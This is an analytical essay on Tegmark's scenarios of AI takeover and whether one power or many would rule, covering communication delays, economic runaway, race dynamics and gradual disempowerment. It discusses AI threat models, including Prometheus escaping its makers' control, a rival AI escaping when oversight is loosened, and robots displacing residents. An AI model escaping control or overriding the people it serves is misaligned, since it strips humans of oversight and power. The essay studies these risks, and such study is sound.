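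Tegmark thinks that a unipolar world would probably be stable with existing technology, even though the present world is "stuck" in a multipolar equilibrium. He imagines a parallel Earth where everyone shares one language, one culture, the same values and the same level of prosperity, under a federal government whose member nations have police but no armies. In the economists' model, disagreement is the main disadvantage of a large country, and Tegmark assumes there is almost none. His example therefore shows that technology no longer prevents a world government, but it provides little evidence about whether people as varied as today's could maintain one.

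### A tenth of a second

Tegmark expects superintelligence to extend the trend toward larger hierarchies, perhaps to whole galaxies, but he also describes a lasting force in the other direction, which is that unnecessary coordination over long distances is wasteful. He remarks that even Stalin didn't try to regulate exactly when citizens went to the bathroom. The speed of light makes the waste worse, since a person taking orders from an AI in the Andromeda galaxy would wait more than five million years for each reply.

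Tegmark thinks the delay matters even on Earth. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the planet and 0.13 to go there and back, which he rounds to 0.1. (Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so a real message needs about 0.2.) An Earth-sized mind could therefore have thoughts that involve all its parts only about as fast as a human thinks. In 0.1 seconds, a small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second would get through 100 million operations. A human having that many thoughts, at 0.1 seconds each, would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months. Tegmark compares a small AI waiting for permission from a planet-sized one to a person in Columbus's time asking for permission by letter across the Atlantic.

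The arithmetic is right, but it equates one machine operation with one human thought, and an operation may only add two numbers. A language model needs a huge number of operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, the Chinese model uses 49 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter, a token takes about 100 billion operations, so Tegmark's small AI would need over a minute and a half to produce one.

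Real models are much faster because their chips do many operations at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro produces 78.1 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is up to 14 times its standard speed, so the standard speed is about 54. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) states that the chip maker Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet aim for up to 3,000. The table converts these speeds into human terms, assuming that a token is three-quarters of a word and that a person speaks 150 words a minute.

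| System | Tokens per second | Tokens in 0.13 seconds | Time for a person to say as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 7 | 2 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 10 | 3 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 100 | 30 seconds |
| Gimlet and Cerebras goal | 3,000 | 400 | 2 minutes |

So the four months shrink to between two seconds and two minutes. For AI systems at 2026 speeds, the delay in sending a message around the world is more like a pause in a phone call than the wait for a letter carried by ship. Tegmark was writing about superintelligence, which might be much faster, but a model would have to produce about 250 million tokens a second, over 300,000 times the Ultrafast speed, before the delay was equivalent to four months.

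How often an AI asks for permission matters more than how fast it thinks. At 750 tokens a second, an AI that waited for approval after every token would work about a hundred times more slowly. A task of 10,000 tokens takes it 13 seconds, so asking once per task would add only 1%. A message to Mars and back takes between 6 and 44 minutes, and in 6 minutes the same AI could write 270,000 tokens. A ruler on Earth would therefore have to hand over whole projects instead of single tasks.

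The speed of light limits micromanagement, but it does not prevent a single power from ruling a large territory through delegates, as Rome did with provinces that took weeks to reach. Bostrom's singleton can leave almost every decision to others as long as nobody can overturn its most important rules.

### Prometheus's self-control problem

A ruler who delegates has to worry about loyalty. Rome's generals commanded armies far from the capital, and several used them to make themselves emperor. Tegmark says Prometheus, the AI that the Omegas had to control in his Omega story, faced a similar danger. Before escaping, it thought carefully about how to avoid "mind fragmentation", because its modules would run on computers around the world and each would need goals and incentives that made it act as part of one entity.

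Prometheus can copy itself, which gives it an advantage over an emperor. Identical copies resemble the cells of a body, which need little policing because they share the same genes. But identical copies can still become rivals if their goal refers to themselves. Copies with the goal of making a certain company succeed agree about what should happen, while copies that each have the goal of staying running may fight over computers if there are too few for all of them. Modules that learn from different experiences also may not remain identical for long, especially if they have to act before they can consult each other.

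Tegmark concludes that nobody knows how large a system an AI could control, directly or through a hierarchy, even after a fast takeoff. This uncertainty affects the unipolar scenarios earlier in the chapter, because an AI might defeat every outside rival and then split into several powers.

### Empires in space

In chapter 6, under the heading "Cosmic Hierarchies", Tegmark applies the same reasoning to life that has spread across galaxies. Larger minds can have more complex thoughts but have them more slowly. A mind the size of a galaxy would need about 100,000 years for each thought that involved all of it. He expects advanced life to leave quick tasks to small parts, as animals already do. For example, a person blinks at an approaching fly before the information reaches most of the brain.

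Cooperation over such distances needs a reason, and on Earth the reason has often been trade. In Tegmark's example, mining a kilogram of silver costs as much as mining 300 kilograms of copper in one region and 100 kilograms in another, so both regions gain by swapping 200 kilograms of copper for one of silver. A superintelligence that could rearrange particles at will would turn its copper into silver instead of trading for it. Almost the only thing worth sending would then be information that takes a huge amount of computing to produce, such as mathematical proofs, scientific answers or designs. Tegmark makes an exception for matter needed in vast engineering projects, such as holding galaxies together against dark energy, which drives the expansion of the universe.

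A central hub could attract distant civilisations by offering them answers, defence and a backup of their minds. In return, they could work on problems whose solutions the hub is willing to wait thousands or millions of years for. But information is hard to use for control because, as Tegmark notes in *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from the book, anyone can give it away and still keep it. Once a civilisation has a useful design, it no longer needs the hub for it, so the hub must keep discovering things that the other civilisations can't find for themselves.

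A hub could instead use force. Troops would take far too long to arrive, so Tegmark imagines the hub posting an automated guard beside each civilisation. The guard sits next to a white dwarf, the burnt-out core of a star, which the hub has brought close to 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. Above that limit, the white dwarf explodes as a supernova. If the civilisation fails to deliver its monthly tax, the guard adds enough mass to set off the explosion. A galaxy-sized civilisation could face a similar threat from gas fed into the black hole at its centre.

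Tegmark wants the guard to be fairly stupid, because a simple program is easier to make completely loyal. The taxes he suggests, such as proofs and a cosmic version of bitcoin, suit such a guard because they can be very hard to produce but easy to check. The guard would have much more trouble detecting a secret plan by its subjects to disable it.

A guard that never asks for instructions has nobody to correct its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly decides that a payment is missing once in every million monthly checks. After a million checks, there is a 63% chance that it has destroyed a loyal civilisation. That would take about 83,000 years, less time than a message needs to cross the galaxy. Tegmark leaves open whether cosmic cooperation would rest mainly on benefits or on threats, because physics seems to allow both, and he thinks the answer depends on the goals of whoever is in charge.

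## Does a slow takeoff lead to many powers or to one?

Tegmark expects a slow takeoff to lead to many powers mainly for economic reasons (chapter 4, p. 150). The Omegas got rich because nobody else had an AI that could do MTurk tasks. If the key breakthroughs had come one at a time over decades, other companies would have caught up, and they would have undercut each other until the tasks cost almost nothing. No company would then have earned the windfall that paid for the Omegas' takeover.

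Thinner profit margins would greatly slow the Omegas' growth. They double their money every eight hours, so each dollar they put in brings back two. If competition cut that return to $1.01, doubling would take about 23 days, and at $1.001 it would take 231 days. If prices fell to cost, their money would never grow.

Tegmark claims only a tendency, and this argument for it requires rivals to have similar products and enough computers to serve everyone. While chips are scarce, sellers can charge well above cost. The Omegas needed sales because they started small, whereas a laboratory backed by a rich parent company or a government could keep its best AI to itself.

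### Would a balance last?

A world that starts with many powers may not stay that way. Tegmark thinks a world government could be stable, and in chapter 5 he asks why a balance among several superintelligences should last for millennia, "rather than the AIs merging or the smartest one taking over" (p. 166). If competing groups of humans each control a superintelligence, a group that thinks its AI is stronger may be tempted to strike first (p. 180). The weaker side might then loosen its control over its AI to win, and the AI could escape.

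Suppose that two powers share a world worth 100 equally, and that a war would destroy 40 and leave the winner with the other 60. Since each power has 50 in peacetime, it would gain on average by striking first only if its chance of winning were above 83%. Both powers can believe their odds are that good, though at most one can be right. If the loser could retaliate and raise the destruction to 90, the winner would keep only 10, and neither power would gain by attacking even if victory were certain. Nuclear weapons have arguably deterred war in this way. The stability of a balance among AIs may therefore depend on whether a superintelligence could disable a rival's weapons before the rival used them.

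Tegmark leaves the question open, but in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom judges it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Like Tegmark, he extrapolates the trend toward larger hierarchies and thinks that surveillance could help central power and cryptography could hinder it. A catastrophe might also increase support for a singleton, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

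Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it has no deadline and a singleton could be a moral code that everyone enforced on each other, not only a government or a machine. Even if a slow takeoff produced many powers, he could still turn out to be right centuries later.

A better argument for a single power than the trend comes from Bostrom's remark that a singleton might be permanent once it forms. If a multipolar world had a 5% chance of turning into a singleton each century, and no singleton ever broke up, the chance that one had formed would be 40% after 1,000 years and 92% after 5,000. But the chance per century could fall, for example if life spread too far for anyone to control.

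The economist Robin Hanson finds the case for a single AI weak. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a 2017 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that one team could stay ahead if it grew fast enough, but objects that this is little evidence of how likely such growth is. He adds that a slow trend toward coordination hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world.

That criticism is fair to the Omega story, which assumes a fast takeoff without arguing for it, but less fair to the pages on slow takeoff. Hanson's quotation about growing hierarchies stops just before Tegmark explains why distance favours decentralisation, and the remarks on pp. 166 and 180 are tentative, since one is a question and the other is qualified with "might". Still, Hanson is right about the book's emphasis. Of the twelve futures in chapter 5, five feature a single superintelligence and only one is about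 many competing ones. After raising the danger of war between rival AIs, Tegmark spends the rest of that section on cases with a single AI.

### How long can a leader stay ahead?

Tegmark assumes a slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. But if all technology is advancing faster, a short lead might give as much of an advantage as a long one used to. Kokotajlo (2019) makes this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assuming a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, he thinks Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times, about four months.

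A company could build such a lead by using everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. It would not have to sell anything in the meantime, because investors or a parent company could cover its losses, as DeepMind's parent had done for years. This is also a good reply to Tegmark's price argument. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

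He later found a mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If rivals discover 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, the rivals need three years to match them. If they speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 such ideas, enough for a 30-year lead at the old pace.

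Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind represents public discoveries, so the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

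This brings him much closer to Tegmark's view, though he doesn't rule out a single winner. He thinks a company that did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. He also points out that such a company wouldn't need to defeat its government in a war if it could gain control through lobbying and activism.

The late-2026 speed-up that METR found at Anthropic would widen the company's lead if it came from models that rivals couldn't use or match. However, DeepMind also credits AI with helping its research. If every leading laboratory doubled its pace and the leader had no more secrets than before, a six-month lead would shrink to three months.

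### Growth that widens the gap

A leader might also pull away economically. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with twice its rival's output stays exactly twice as large if both grow at the same rate. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers what happens if growth keeps speeding up, because AI lets an economy turn its output into more workers. He uses a formula in which Y0 is the starting output, t is time and k sets the speed:

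Y = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy always grows faster. The table uses k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite at time 50, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. The smaller economy follows the same path 50 units of time later, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, but without the wind.

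Trade and copying make it harder for a leading country to pull away. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. He thinks the United States might reach about 70% if AI raised its share as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

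The leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which Davidson thinks might be extremely hard because American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. He tentatively expects that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop this spread.

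Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to overtake the rest of the world, though it's possible. In his example, a company owns $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. He first estimated that doubling would take about a year after AGI, but has since come to think that much faster growth is more plausible.

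In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated a contest between two economies 4,000 times. The leader starts ahead in technology, AI use and hardware, and feedback then either widens or closes the gap. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts, depending on how quickly investment responds to productivity gains.

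| Head start | Investment responds | Gap tends to close | Gap tends to widen, but stays below 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gap tends to close in about a fifth of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly makes the winners more dominant. In the middle group, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which hardly amounts to dominance.

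Sytsma finds that an intelligence explosion in the model is sufficient but not necessary for dominance, though dominance without one is rare. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 included an explosion. In 80 of the other 82, the main cause was that the leader reinvested its income in hardware. In the remaining two, wider use of AI produced lessons that improved the AI, which in turn led to wider use.

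The settings also produced an intelligence explosion in about 62% of all runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the rest. The totals in the table therefore depend heavily on how often Sytsma assumed an explosion, so they can't be read as probabilities.

Slower contests are also easier to influence. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by slowing the leader's research and restricting its chips and construction. The strongest version of this response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of cases with one.

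Neither Davidson nor Sytsma models war, but growth that could let one country dominate peacefully may also make war more likely, because a country that is falling behind has more reason to start one. In the earlier example, a power that expected its half of the world to shrink to 2% would gain by striking if it had better than a one-in-thirty chance of winning.

### A balance that leaves humans out

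Even a stable balance among AIs might leave humans with no power. In the "libertarian utopia" of chapter 5, many superintelligent AIs compete under a system whose only rule is to protect private property. They own most of the zones where nearly all computing takes place, and nobody else can challenge them. Many people live comfortably in other zones, some on a guaranteed income they received in exchange for land, but they have nothing else the AIs want to buy.

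Tegmark doubts this would last. AIs that don't need humans have little reason to respect human property, and even those that did could persuade people to sell more and more land.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that competition could take power away from humans without any AI planning it. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But a company that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that handed decisions to faster and cheaper AI, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. A government that depended on taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue.

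Automated police and soldiers would also make revolt harder. In the public goods game, an enforcer with an army of machines would no longer have to fear that all ten people would refuse to pay together.

Tegmark's price argument implies that if competition drives the price of an MTurk task down to almost nothing, no company can get rich like the Omegas, but the people who did those tasks for a living also lose their income.

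Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose humans earn 60 units in an economy of 100, roughly labour's share in the United States. If the economy grows to 10,000 and humans earn 120, they are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share has fallen to 1.2%. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

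Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to organise against the changes, perhaps with major social conflict, which could slow or redirect the changes. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Strikes and taxes on wages give people leverage only while the economy still needs their work, so the extra time that a slow takeoff gives them is most useful early on.

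A single power could in principle stop this competition. Bostrom lists preventing arms races and harmful evolutionary pressures among the advantages of a singleton. But if a singleton turned out badly, its people would have no better-run country to copy or escape to.

### Tegmark on races since 2017

Tegmark has since become much less neutral about rival powers building AGI. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he attacks the "entente" strategy that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had described. A coalition of democracies would race to get ahead in AI, block its adversaries' access to chips and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose if either one built it.

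Tegmark would rather countries develop "tool AI", which people can control, and hold back AGI until its makers can give quantitative safety guarantees. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest.

Whether self-interest is enough depends partly on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose any AGI has a 20% chance of staying under control. If the first AGI stays under control, the country that built it gains 100 and its rival loses 50; otherwise both lose 100. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the average result for one country.

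| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −90 |
| Race | −60 | −75 |

Each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is holding back or racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, so restraint could last without an enforcer if each side could check on the other.

Tegmark also expects a race to make both sides cut corners on safety. If that reduced the chance of controlling AGI below 8%, while a lone racer still had a 20% chance, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. But if control were more likely than not in every case, each country would want to race. The dispute over the entente is therefore largely about how controllable AGI will be.

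Tegmark later wrote that the AI safety community was splitting over the same issue. One camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes superintelligence is inevitable and its own side should build it. In October 2026, the headline of Zazoom's *Max Tegmark lancia l'allarme sull'intelligenza artificiale* described the rival AI executives Elon Musk and Sam Altman as prisoners of the same race. That would put them in the right-hand column of the table, where neither gains by stopping alone.

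That month Tegmark also argued that superintelligence would be a new species, in an interview that InternetUA summarised in *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). He asked whether humans would remain in charge of the Earth and, if not, why they should agree to that. In one of his examples, robots decide to cover California with data centres and treat residents who defend their homes as an obstacle. The residents would be in much the same position whether one superintelligence or several controlled the robots.
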